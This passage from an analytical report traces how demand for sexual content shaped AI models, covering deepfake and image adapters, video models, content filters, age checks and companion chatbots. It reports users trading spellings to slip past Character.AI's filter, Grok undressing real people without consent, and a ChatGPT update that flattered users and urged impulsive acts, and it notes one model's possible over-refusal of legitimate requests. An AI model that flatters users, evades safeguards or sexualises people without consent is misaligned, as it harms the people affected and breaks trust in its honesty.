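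*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) found that training on roleplay data significantly harmed its models' general ability to carry out tasks as agents. Such harm may explain why MiniMax sells a separate roleplay model. The same training raised the KuaiRP models' safety scores. The larger model's score rose from 95.2 to 97.9 on sexual prompts and from 42.5 to 73.5 on prompts designed to trick it. M2-her scored 94.1 and 66.2. A company's roleplay model can therefore be stricter than its base model, while many hobbyists train their models to be less strict.

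Other developers discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, but their models are still good at playing out a story. In MiniMax's storytelling tests, Claude stood out for moving the plot steadily forward.

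## Image and video models fine-tuned for sexual content

Hobbyists have adapted even more image models than language models for sexual use. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found about 56,000 NSFW-tagged models on Civitai based on some version of Stable Diffusion, more than four times the number of uncensored language models on Hugging Face in early 2026. Sexual demand for open image tools predates Stable Diffusion, and the earliest uses were abusive.

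### The first deepfakes

In 2017 an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted software that replaced one person's face in a video with someone else's. Members of the user's forum mostly put famous women's faces onto the bodies of porn performers. According to Nextgov's *Google Gave the World Powerful AI Tools, and the World Made Porn* (2018), the forum had more than 91,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in February 2018. Another Reddit user had already released a simpler app based on TensorFlow, a free AI toolkit that Google published in 2015.

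The ban closed the forum, but the code kept circulating. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) describes how a programmer copied it from Reddit to GitHub, a site for sharing software, where it became the basis for many open-source projects. In 2019, Deeptrace, a company that detects deepfakes, found that most amateur deepfakes were made with code from eight GitHub projects, all versions of the original, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Deeptrace also found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, and that all of those showed women.

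Demand for fake pornography shaped the development of free face-swapping tools. Without it, they would probably have appeared later and been built on different code. Academic labs had more realistic methods than these tools, but some kept them private. Siwei Lyu, who studies forged images, told IEEE Spectrum that his group never published its code because that would be too dangerous.

The influence has limits. Most of the demand was for non-consensual intimate imagery, so it is weak evidence of how adults who want ordinary erotica have changed generative AI. Today's image generators are also not based on the Reddit code. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture matches the description. Even the project that Widder and colleagues studied moved away from its origins, since its leaders rewrote the code and banned all talk of sexual material from its forums.

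### Why Stable Diffusion mattered

In April 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator that could make realistic pictures from a sentence. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the finished pictures and kept the model's weights private. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 to make fake intimate images of individuals on a large scale.

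Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022. Its training pictures came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web that contained a good deal of pornography. In 2023 a researcher also found child sexual abuse material in the collection. The release included a safety filter, but this was a separate program that checked finished pictures, and people running the model at home could switch it off. The licence restricted misuse, but Stability AI had no practical way to enforce it on private computers.

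The combination of open weights and training data that included nudity mattered more than any one of these choices. It gave hobbyists a model that could already roughly depict naked people and that they could specialise. Without nudity in the data, they would have had to train the model to depict it themselves, and if the weights had been private, Stability AI could have blocked sexual pictures on its own servers. Within months, enthusiasts had made sexual fine-tunes and simple programs for running them.

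The pornography in Stable Diffusion's training data seems to have come from collecting web images with little selection, and there is no sign that anyone included it to please customers. Sexual demand does not explain why the model existed or could draw nudity.

### Taking nudity out

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, after using an automatic filter to remove sexual pictures from the training data. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users on Discord that the company had to choose between blocking pictures of children and blocking sexual ones, because users of an open model that could make both would be able to combine them (Fortune, 2022).

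Enthusiasts largely ignored the new version. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai's images for three words for nudity and found 128 results for version 2 and at least 179,000 for version 1. They also counted the models built on each version and gave the ratio of NSFW models to others, from which the number of others can be estimated.

| Version | Sexual images in training data | NSFW-tagged models on Civitai | Other models (estimated) | NSFW share |
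|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 (August 2022) | Many | 37,075 | 76,000 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (November 2022) | Mostly removed | 186 | 930 | 17% |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 28,000 | 41% |

The number of NSFW models fell by a factor of about 200 between versions 1 and 2, while the number of other models fell by a factor of about 80. The missing nudity can't fully explain the drop unless it also put off people who had no interest in nudity.

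Version 2 may have annoyed users for other reasons. It no longer responded to the names of famous living artists, and it was worse at producing recognisable images of celebrities. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected*, the loss of the artists' names made people angriest. The software also interpreted prompts differently, so old ones gave different results.

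Another possibility is that a large minority kept everyone else on version 1. Someone who makes landscape adapters wants them to work with the base model that most people have installed. If a third of model makers stay with version 1 because they want nudity, the landscape maker has a reason to stay as well, and each new adapter for version 1 gives the next person more reason to stay. Some Reddit users said that people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't produce NSFW content, but a handful of posts isn't enough to tell how many would have switched otherwise.

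If this reaction pushed Stability AI to put nudity back, it would be a striking example of demand shaping a model. Kamachee and colleagues think the company did put nudity back, starting with SDXL. They infer this from SDXL's popularity for sexual pictures, because Stability AI's technical report on the model doesn't say what it did about sexual images. Popularity is weak evidence because enthusiasts could have added most of the nudity themselves, and they would have been readier to do so for a model they liked in other respects. Even if Stability AI did loosen the filter, it may have done so to improve anatomy or to keep customers who cared about art. The order of events is consistent with users having forced the change, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

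Stability AI again filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. When it released a downloadable version in June 2024, users mocked the mangled bodies it produced, especially in pictures of women lying on grass, and many blamed the filter. A model trained on few nude images may well be worse at drawing anatomy. But the downloadable model was also smaller than the one Stability AI offered as a paid service, which could also explain the errors. That August a new company, Black Forest Labs, released the open-weight model Flux, and many enthusiasts moved to it.

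### Anime, Pony and NovelAI

Old base models stayed in use for a long time. Wagner and Cetinic listed the 30 adapters with the most downloads on Civitai in January 2025. At least 21 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was by then more than two years old, and the list shows none for version 2. Downloads accumulate, which favours older models, but version 2 was nearly as old, so age alone does not explain the difference.

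Three of the 30 adapters were for Pony, PurpleSmart.AI's line of models for drawn characters. The name comes from fan art of the cartoon *My Little Pony*, but the models now cover anime and other cartoon styles. One Pony adapter, a collection of art styles, came second on the list with about 520,000 downloads. Another was for pornographic anime. Several of the most popular adapters for other models had no sexual purpose and helped the software avoid faults such as badly drawn hands.

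Anime has had a less visible influence through captions. Training an adapter requires a written description of each picture, and many people use software to write them. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning software for about 11,000 of Civitai's 40,000 most-downloaded models. More than 70% of these had captions in the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexual tags and few for subjects such as nature or art history. Among the adapters that copied real people, 42.6% had Danbooru tags. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one sexual tag in those captions.

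People use terms from an anime site, many of them sexual, to describe photographs of real women to image models. Without demand for erotic anime, adapter makers would probably have settled on a different vocabulary. This is a clear example of demand shaping generative AI, but only in hobbyist models.

NovelAI, a subscription service popular for adult stories and anime pictures, also influenced mainstream models. The software used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion usually cropped tall pictures to squares, often at the head or feet, so the model learned to draw people cropped in the same way. In an October 2022 blog post, NovelAI described grouping its training pictures by shape to keep much more of each one. Stability AI did the same for SDXL, and the SDXL technical report calls the method common practice and cites NovelAI's post.

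But fashion shops also want pictures that show the whole person, so somebody would very likely have fixed the problem soon anyway. NovelAI's customers may have affected who fixed it first. Someone also leaked the company's anime model that same month, and hobbyists built many of their early models from it.

### Adapters and copies of real people

Wagner and Cetinic counted 232,164 items shared on Civitai up to January 2025, of which 94% were adapters and 4% were complete models. Half of all models were tagged "character", the most common tag, and a third were tagged "anime". About 21% of models tagged "woman" were also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3% of adapters tagged "man".

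Estimates of how many of these models are for sexual content depend on whether one counts by name or by tag. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that only 3.3% of 7,119 Stable Diffusion adapters on Civitai had names indicating a sexual purpose, whereas the NSFW tags above give a third or more. An adapter for a cartoon heroine, for example, may have an innocent name and an NSFW tag. Tags are probably the better guide to what a model can do, while names are a better guide to what it is mainly for.

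Sexual models also receive a disproportionate share of downloads. Among the Flux models on Hugging Face that Hawkins and colleagues examined, the 3.4% with sexual names received 12.6% of downloads. Among Stable Diffusion models, the 4.6% with sexual names received 9.3%.

About 15% of Civitai's adapters, or 33,804, copied a real person. Hawkins and colleagues searched the site for the tag "celebrity" and found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads. Both teams studied the same site at about the same time, so their counts must largely overlap and should not be added together. Some of the people tagged as celebrities were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

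These counts don't show how many people used the models for sexual images, since an adapter that copies an actor's face can also make non-sexual ones. Only 14.5% of the "celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and just 46 had the tag "nsfw", but Civitai already banned explicit pictures of real people, which gave makers a reason to avoid such tags. The choice of people is better evidence of sexual use. Hawkins and colleagues labelled 2,083 models of real people by hand and found that 96% copied women, and that models of women accounted for 98% of the group's downloads on Civitai. Such a ratio would be very unlikely if people used the models mainly for satire and portraits.

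Money seems to have motivated little of this activity. The "celebrity" models earned about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents each. About 2,800 people had uploaded them. Half had shared only one, while a single user had shared 975. Copies of real people were also a smaller part of Civitai's market for paid requests. Ghosh and colleagues confirmed 323 among 4,847 requests, or about 7%.

The release of Flux coincided with a jump in new adapters that reproduce the likenesses of real people. By December 2024, these made up 44% of the Flux adapters in a sample from Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues, who collected the sample, attribute the jump to the model's quality and the ease of adapting it. This fits a common pattern in which a company releases a better general model and people who want sexual or abusive images adapt it within weeks.

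Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 such models on Hugging Face. That figure soon became outdated because, when Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users reposted about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

### Open video models

Alibaba's Wan is now the main open model for both sexual and other video. Kamachee and colleagues chose ten families of open video models that were popular on Hugging Face in October 2025 and measured how often each came up in sexual and non-sexual settings. They searched three adult and three general Reddit forums, searched for models on Civitai and on a site that archives its models, and counted the videos posted on Civitai. Each cell below gives a family's share of the adult results, followed by its share of the non-adult results.

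| Model family | Reddit search hits | Model search hits on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% | 94% / 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% | Not counted |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% | 5% / 3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 11% | 6% / 3% | 1% / 6% |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% / 4% | 0.7% / 14% | Not counted |

Wan's share of the adult results is far larger than its share of the others by the first two measures, but the shares are almost equal by the third. On Civitai, nearly everyone who posted a video from one of these models used Wan, whether or not the video was adult. The comparison of videos is also rough, because the team found adult videos by searching for three words but counted the others with no search words and a content filter on.

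Kamachee and colleagues list Wan, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately used for sexual content, but only Wan qualifies on all three measures. HunyuanVideo qualifies only because of a small share of videos, and LTX-Video only because of model searches. Adult Reddit forums hardly mention LTX-Video.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* also found Wan in first place. It used a commercial classifier to identify which models made the fakes on one 4chan board between late January and early March 2026. The classifier attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo. For images, the Stable Diffusion family led with about 42%, followed by Flux with 15%. The image figures exclude photographs in which software had changed only the clothes, because the classifier often mistook these for real. The study has no matching count of ordinary videos, so it can't show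 whether 4chan users preferred Wan more than other people did.

None of this suggests that Alibaba built Wan for sexual video. Its technical report says the company filtered inappropriate material from the training data. Sexual demand seems to have changed what people made from Wan, but not the base model.

### Do developers' choices predict abuse?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers can foresee much of this abuse and could reduce it. They say developers contribute to the harm when they train a realistic model on poorly filtered data, add too few safeguards afterwards and then publish the weights. Websites that host models also contribute if they don't look for and remove abusive ones.

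The history of image models is fairly good evidence that both open release and filtering affect how much a model is used for sexual content. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had similar abilities, but only Stable Diffusion was released openly, and people used it to make intimate fakes. Stable Diffusion 2 also had open weights, but it was filtered and saw much less sexual use. It was also unpopular in general, which makes the filter's effect look bigger than it was.

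The video models support the argument less well. Of the ten developers, only Alibaba mentioned filtering out sexual data in its report, yet people used its model, Wan, for sexual videos more than almost any other. The makers of Mochi 1 reported no precautions, but Mochi hardly appears in the adult results. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections forbidding non-consensual intimate imagery, yet the model had the largest share of hits on the adult Reddit forums. The precautions developers reported are a poor predictor of use across these ten models, and a model's quality and popularity may matter more. Developers may also have done more, or less, than they reported. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten and got one brief reply. They acknowledge that without better information they can't link particular safeguards to particular harms.

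Keeping a model closed is not enough to prevent sexual use either. Grok's video generator, a closed product that allows some sexual content, accounted for 12.7% of the adult hits on Reddit when Kamachee and colleagues added it to their comparison in November 2025. Weeks later, people were using Grok's image editor to make thousands of sexualised pictures an hour. Both cases support the claim that developers' choices matter, but they are evidence against treating the release of open weights as the decisive choice.

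The face-swapping developers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed said that a filter in open code is pointless because anyone can remove it. One added that users would then gather around the unfiltered copy, where nobody enforces any rules. Several thought the technology would have spread without their work. The same reasoning applies to Wan, since people who have already downloaded it will keep it whatever the next developer does.

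Kamachee and colleagues argue that a safeguard can help without stopping everyone. They point to online piracy, where removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined people could still find the files. Many people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill, and extra effort might deter them.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A person looking for pirated films has to search again for each one, while someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it. On the 4chan board, people without the skills asked others to make the fakes, and one producer made 780. Safeguards in new models would do little to stop such a producer, who can keep using the old ones. They might do more to stop companies from using the latest models to build easy-to-use websites, where many unskilled people get fakes without asking anyone.

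Restrictions meant to prevent abusive sexual images would also limit adults who want sexual images of invented or consenting people, because a model needs nearly the same abilities to make both. Kamachee and colleagues accept this drawback, and acknowledge that open models help researchers and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. *World Simulator* (2026), an art project about queer erotica and AI video, criticizes people for celebrating video models as simulations of the human world when the models leave out sex. It takes no position on whether models should include explicit material.

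## Safety filters on sexual content

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check every request and reply, and it can change the rules overnight. Its filters still block some allowed content and miss some forbidden content. Sexual content is especially hard to filter because allowed and forbidden scenes often use the same words.

### Why a good filter blocks so much harmless writing

Suppose a storytelling service allows romance but forbids sexual scenes involving minors, and that 100 of every 100,000 romance scenes break the rule. Its filter blocks 95% of the forbidden scenes and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. For every 100,000 scenes, it blocks 95 forbidden scenes and 1,998 harmless ones (2% of 99,900), or about 21 harmless scenes for each forbidden one.

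If *p* is the share of scenes that are forbidden, *c* the share of those the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless scenes it wrongly flags, the number of harmless scenes blocked for each forbidden one caught is

*f* × (1 − *p*) / (*c* × *p*).

| Forbidden scenes | Harmless scenes blocked per forbidden scene caught |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 210 |

The same filter therefore looks precise on a site full of abuse and clumsy on a site with very little.

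Most filters score each scene and block those above a threshold. Suppose 100 of 100,000 scenes are forbidden, and a filter catches 95 of them but also blocks 2% of the harmless scenes, or about 2,000. Raising the threshold might cut the false alarms to 0.1%, or about 100 scenes, but the filter might then catch only 70 of the forbidden scenes, letting 30 through instead of five.

The longer a conversation, the more likely a filter is to interrupt it by mistake. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a harmless roleplay of 100 messages has an 87% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). In practice the errors cluster, so some roleplays have few or no interruptions and others have many.

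Whether a ratio of 21 to one is acceptable depends on what the filter is for and what happens after a flag. Few people would object if the filter targeted child sexual abuse material and the writer of a harmless scene only had to rephrase a sentence. The ratio is much harder to defend if the filter forbids explicit scenes between adults, or if an employee reads flagged stories.

### AI Dungeon, 2021

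AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the startup Latitude, ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. Players typed what their character did, and the model continued the story. In spring 2021 OpenAI found that some players were producing sexual stories involving children and asked Latitude to act. Latitude began testing a filter that April.

The filter flagged a lot of innocent text. Wired reported complaints that players set off a warning by mentioning an "8-year-old laptop." A rule that looks for a young age near certain other words will make this kind of mistake because it doesn't distinguish a child's age from a computer's.

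Players were at least as angry about privacy. Latitude said its staff might read private stories that the filter flagged, so a false alarm could expose someone's legal erotica to a stranger. Some players said the game had produced sexual material they had not asked for, so the filter could flag them for what the model wrote. Many cancelled their subscriptions.

That August, Latitude said it would stop moderating unpublished single-player stories and instead limit what the model could write. By then, some former players had launched NovelAI, a rival that sold private, unfiltered storytelling. NovelAI grew directly out of the dispute, which is good evidence that demand for uncensored fiction shaped the market.

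### Replika, 2023

In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic roleplay altogether, and chatbots that had played sexual partners began to change the subject. Luka presented this as a safety measure. The change came days after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children.

Subscribers paid about $70 a year for features that included a romantic partner, and the app had advertised its sexual side. Some users therefore felt the seller had taken back what they had bought. Hanson and Bolthouse (2024) studied the discussion on Reddit and took their title from a user who compared the change to removing the guns or cars from *Grand Theft Auto*.

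Others described feeling bereaved. Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues treated the removal as a natural experiment. They found that users felt their companion's identity had been broken, and that those who did were more likely to mourn the old companion and value the new one less. In further experiments, users of AI companions said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

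Forum posts probably overstate how common this distress was, but the experiments also provide evidence of it. The study identifies a harm that a false-alarm rate doesn't measure. Many Replika users believed they had lost a particular partner, whereas someone whose scene is blocked by a filter can usually write another.

In March 2023 Luka restored the old version of Replika for people who had joined before 1 February. Eugenia Kuyda, its founder, acknowledged that some users had lost their relationships because of the earlier update. New customers did not get erotic roleplay at that point, so the change addressed complaints about loss more than a general demand for erotica.

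### Character.AI's filter

Character.AI has banned pornographic content since its early days. Its filter checks the character's reply as the model writes it, so a user might see part of a sentence appear and then vanish. The founders wanted a product for a wide audience, and in the winter of 2022–23 the company told users that it would not support pornography.

Character.AI users signed petitions against its strict filter, traded spellings that got past it and set up separate forums to complain. Frustration with the filter was also one reason hobbyists built Pygmalion, an early open roleplay model. They wanted something similar to Character.AI that people could run themselves.

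Character.AI's filter never blocked romance, which came up in most of the chats that users donated to Stanford researchers. The company was also accused of blocking too little. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into sexualised conversations.

Character.AI introduced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers in December 2024. In November 2025 it stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended chats. This made access depend on a user's age instead of a chat's content, so the accuracy of age checks came to matter more than the accuracy of the filter.

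### Grok's image tools

Elon Musk's xAI marketed its permissiveness as a feature. In August 2025 it launched its Grok Imagine tool with a "spicy" setting for short videos. A reporter for The Verge asked for pictures of Taylor Swift at a festival, applied the setting to one of them and got a video of the singer topless. The reporter had not asked for nudity, and xAI's rules forbade pornographic depictions of real people.

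In late December 2025, xAI's social network X added a button that let users edit any picture posted there. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Several groups then tried to count these images.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate based its estimate of three million on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted between 29 December and 8 January. Using AI-assisted sorting, it classed about 65% as sexualised, a category that included realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses. About 100 pictures in the sample appeared to show children, which implies roughly 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone means the total could be between 19,000 and 28,000.

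The New York Times examined 4.4 million images over nine days and estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. This percentage is lower than the Center's mostly because the category is narrower. The research group AI Forensics examined 20,000 images from the last week of December and found that 53% contained people in minimal clothing. Genevieve Oh, an independent analyst, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one day in early January. The Center's total implies an average of about 11,400 an hour.

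These large counts do not measure consent. The Center did not examine the prompts, so it could not tell edits of strangers' photographs from images of invented people or users' pictures of themselves. Under its definition of sexualised, three million is therefore an upper limit on the number of abusive images, and the true number may be much smaller.

On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images in replies. Days later, after regulators in several countries had opened investigations, it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still got sexualised versions of one another's photographs in most attempts, even when they told it that the person pictured had not agreed.

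The strongest protests against the tool came from the people in the pictures, who had not used it themselves. A filter can't determine from a photograph whether the person in it consents. A complete ban on undressing real people avoids this problem but blocks some harmless requests, such as a woman editing her own holiday photo. Blocking those requests does much less harm than allowing people to be undressed without their consent.

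### OpenAI's "adult mode"

Two months before Grok's edit button appeared, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The company already allowed written erotica in some contexts, but the plan went further. Altman said the company should "treat adult users like adults".

Sam Altman compares OpenAI's policy to film ratings, which restrict children while leaving adults free to choose (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI would still forbid content that harmed others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently. The investor Mark Cuban replied that he did not see how OpenAI could keep children out, and that nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots could be for young adults.

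The announcement reversed the tone Altman had taken two months earlier. In August he had told an interviewer he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar", his example of something that would increase growth but work against the company's long-term goals.

OpenAI planned to launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In late March the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) and heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* both summarise that report, so they do not independently confirm it.

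Age checks were one obstacle. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour, and The Next Web put the error rate at about 10%, while heise online put it above 10%. Neither explains which mistakes the figure counts, and that makes a large difference. Among 1,000 users, 100 of them under 18, a system that misjudged a tenth of each group would let in 10 minors and shut out 90 adults. If the 10% instead refers to all users, nearly all the mistakes could be adults mistaken for teenagers, because OpenAI had said it would apply its under-18 settings when unsure.

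An adult whom an age-prediction system mistakes for a minor can prove their age to an outside verification service, but a 15-year-old whom it mistakes for an adult has no reason to report the error. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, by OpenAI's count. If one in twenty were a minor, a 10% error rate among minors would misclassify five million of them as adults.

OpenAI's advisers worried about adults as well, warning that sexual conversations could create unhealthy attachments. One said the company risked building a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some employees questioned whether erotica served the company's mission.

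OpenAI had taught its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than they had expected to train them to produce some of it reliably. When the engineers included sexual material in the training data, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out.

OpenAI had to get its model to write some sexual content while still reliably refusing the rest. The refusing was probably the harder part, since hobbyists easily remove refusals from open models. Refusal training may give a model a general tendency to refuse sexual requests more than a set of separate prohibitions, and weakening that tendency would then loosen several prohibitions at once. The engineers' reported problem fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

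Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". That judgement fits badly with Altman's August remark about growth, though both could be right if erotica would attract many users but bring in little money compared with business customers.

It is hard to say which reason decided the matter. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection may have been decisive. OpenAI had also announced the end of its video app Sora that week, so it was cutting consumer projects unrelated to sex as well.

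Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and the existing limits remained. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the models that ChatGPT began using that August, found that the main model avoided disallowed sexual content in 91.4% of a set of deliberately difficult conversations, down from 97.0% for the version it replaced. OpenAI made up for the drop with a separate check to stop "graphic erotic content" from reaching users of any age, which made some limits for adults firmer than before.

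### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings and filters that it turns on for users it knows or suspects are aged 13 to 17. The rules for these accounts forbid first-person sexual roleplay, even when it is not explicit. Under the same rules, the model should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings.

Testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in both periods. Its advice on puberty and coming out was generally suitable for the age group, which is some evidence that the filter did not also block sex education.

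The romance filter missed indirect approaches. ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?" or "Did you see any hot guys at the gym today?", it answered as a partner would. The filter seems to react more to romantic statements than to romantic situations. If it blocked these questions too, it would probably also block a teenager rehearsing a difficult talk with a boyfriend.

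A larger weakness was the age check. Testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on topics like middle school homework and locker combinations. They also gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched an account to the teen settings. If the system caught 90% of minors and each account were an independent test, the chance of missing even three in a row would be one in a thousand. The accounts were not independent, since the same team ran them all, and a week of history may be too short for a system that also relies on account activity over time. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a system that misses only 10% of minors.

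Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk for children, mostly because of missed referrals in mental health crises rather than sexual content. The two rounds of testing were weeks apart, so changes to the underlying model may explain some differences. Teen mode seems to have changed little, at least on sexual roleplay. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the new version was not acting very differently from the old one.

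OpenAI's own scores are higher. They measure the share of replies to difficult prompts that followed its rules for teenagers. OpenAI first published these scores in August, and GPT-6, released in September, improved on them.

| Model | Sexual content | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June version) | 96.2% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 97.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 98.4% | 92.7% |
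| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol (September) | Higher than GPT-5.6 Sol | Higher than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Luna (September) | Higher than GPT-5.6 Luna | Higher than GPT-5.6 Luna |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the under-18 tests. If the sexual content test was the same as in August, both models broke the rules in fewer than 2.9% of its cases. OpenAI warns that the prompts are unusually hard, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT breaks the rules in ordinary use. The scores also apply only when the under-18 protections are on. A 13-year-old could still get the adult version of a model that scored 100%, because the age check is a separate system.

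The scores also count only unsafe answers, so a model would lose no points on sexual content for refusing every question about contraception. OpenAI tests separately for needless refusals and reports that the GPT-6 models make fewer of them than earlier models. But it acknowledges that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores for resisting manipulation may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

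### What each side has to show

One argument for allowing erotica is that sexual fiction is legal for adults in most democracies and is a large part of ordinary publishing. A novelist or a couple writing together harms nobody, and because offences are rare, a strict filter will mostly stop people like them. Teenagers also have good reasons to ask about sex, and those who are refused may turn to worse sources.

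Adults who are refused sexual content don't necessarily stop seeking it. AI Dungeon's players moved to NovelAI, and people who disliked Character.AI's filter helped build Pygmalion. The Next Web reports that smaller companies with less public scrutiny already serve the market that OpenAI left alone. A user who leaves ChatGPT for one of them may lose protections unrelated to sex, such as crisis referrals.

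The case for restriction is strongest for abuse, such as sexual material involving children or nude images made from someone's photograph without their consent. Preventing this abuse matters more than any customer's freedom, and a company can refuse such requests while allowing fiction about invented adults. Abuse therefore doesn't justify a ban on all erotica, but the difficulty OpenAI had in keeping its models within a new boundary shows that allowing erotica can weaken protection against abuse.

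Protecting minors depends on a reliable age check, which would let a company give adults explicit fiction and keep strict settings for everyone else. If the check fails as often as the tests suggest, the company has to choose between exposing some children to explicit content and asking all adults for identification, which many would refuse to give to a service that stores their sexual fantasies.

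The argument that sexual content fosters dependence is the least settled. Replika users' suffering when the company took away their intimate partners shows that they were strongly attached, but not that sexual content caused the attachment. It could support either never offering such partners or never withdrawing them. To isolate the effect of sexual content, researchers would need to compare similar people using the same chatbot with and without it, over a long enough period to see who wanted to stop and couldn't.

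## Emotional attachment to general assistants

OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of the messages it sampled. But when the company replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who thought of the old model as a friend or partner protested so strongly that OpenAI brought it back. The company later made newer models warmer and began testing them for replies that encourage dependence.

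### Why models become warm

A chatbot's manner comes mostly from a late stage of training. The model writes replies to sample requests, the developer scores them on several measures, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the measures for ChatGPT include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight the developer gives each measure.

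Suppose someone asks about leaving a secure job to open a bar. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and an admiring one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval counts for two fifths, the admiring reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. This can happen even when users aren't looking for companionship, since a programmer may enjoy praise for clumsy code as much as a lonely person enjoys sympathy.

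Memory and voice make the model seem like the same companion each time. The model retains nothing between chats, but the service can store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, so ChatGPT can ask about an interview the user mentioned earlier. AllSides' *This is our last day together* (2024), which takes its title from something a person said to GPT-4o, reports that OpenAI saw people form emotional bonds with the model during testing. The company warned that the model's ability to remember personal details could make people too reliant on it.

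### The flattering update

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. The update it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training measure. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had limited flattery. Besides flattering users, the new version endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

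Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. It had no release test for flattery, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release checks. The episode shows how training on user approval can go wrong, but it is weak evidence that demand for companionship shaped ChatGPT, because the ratings came from all kinds of users.

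### The protest over GPT-4o

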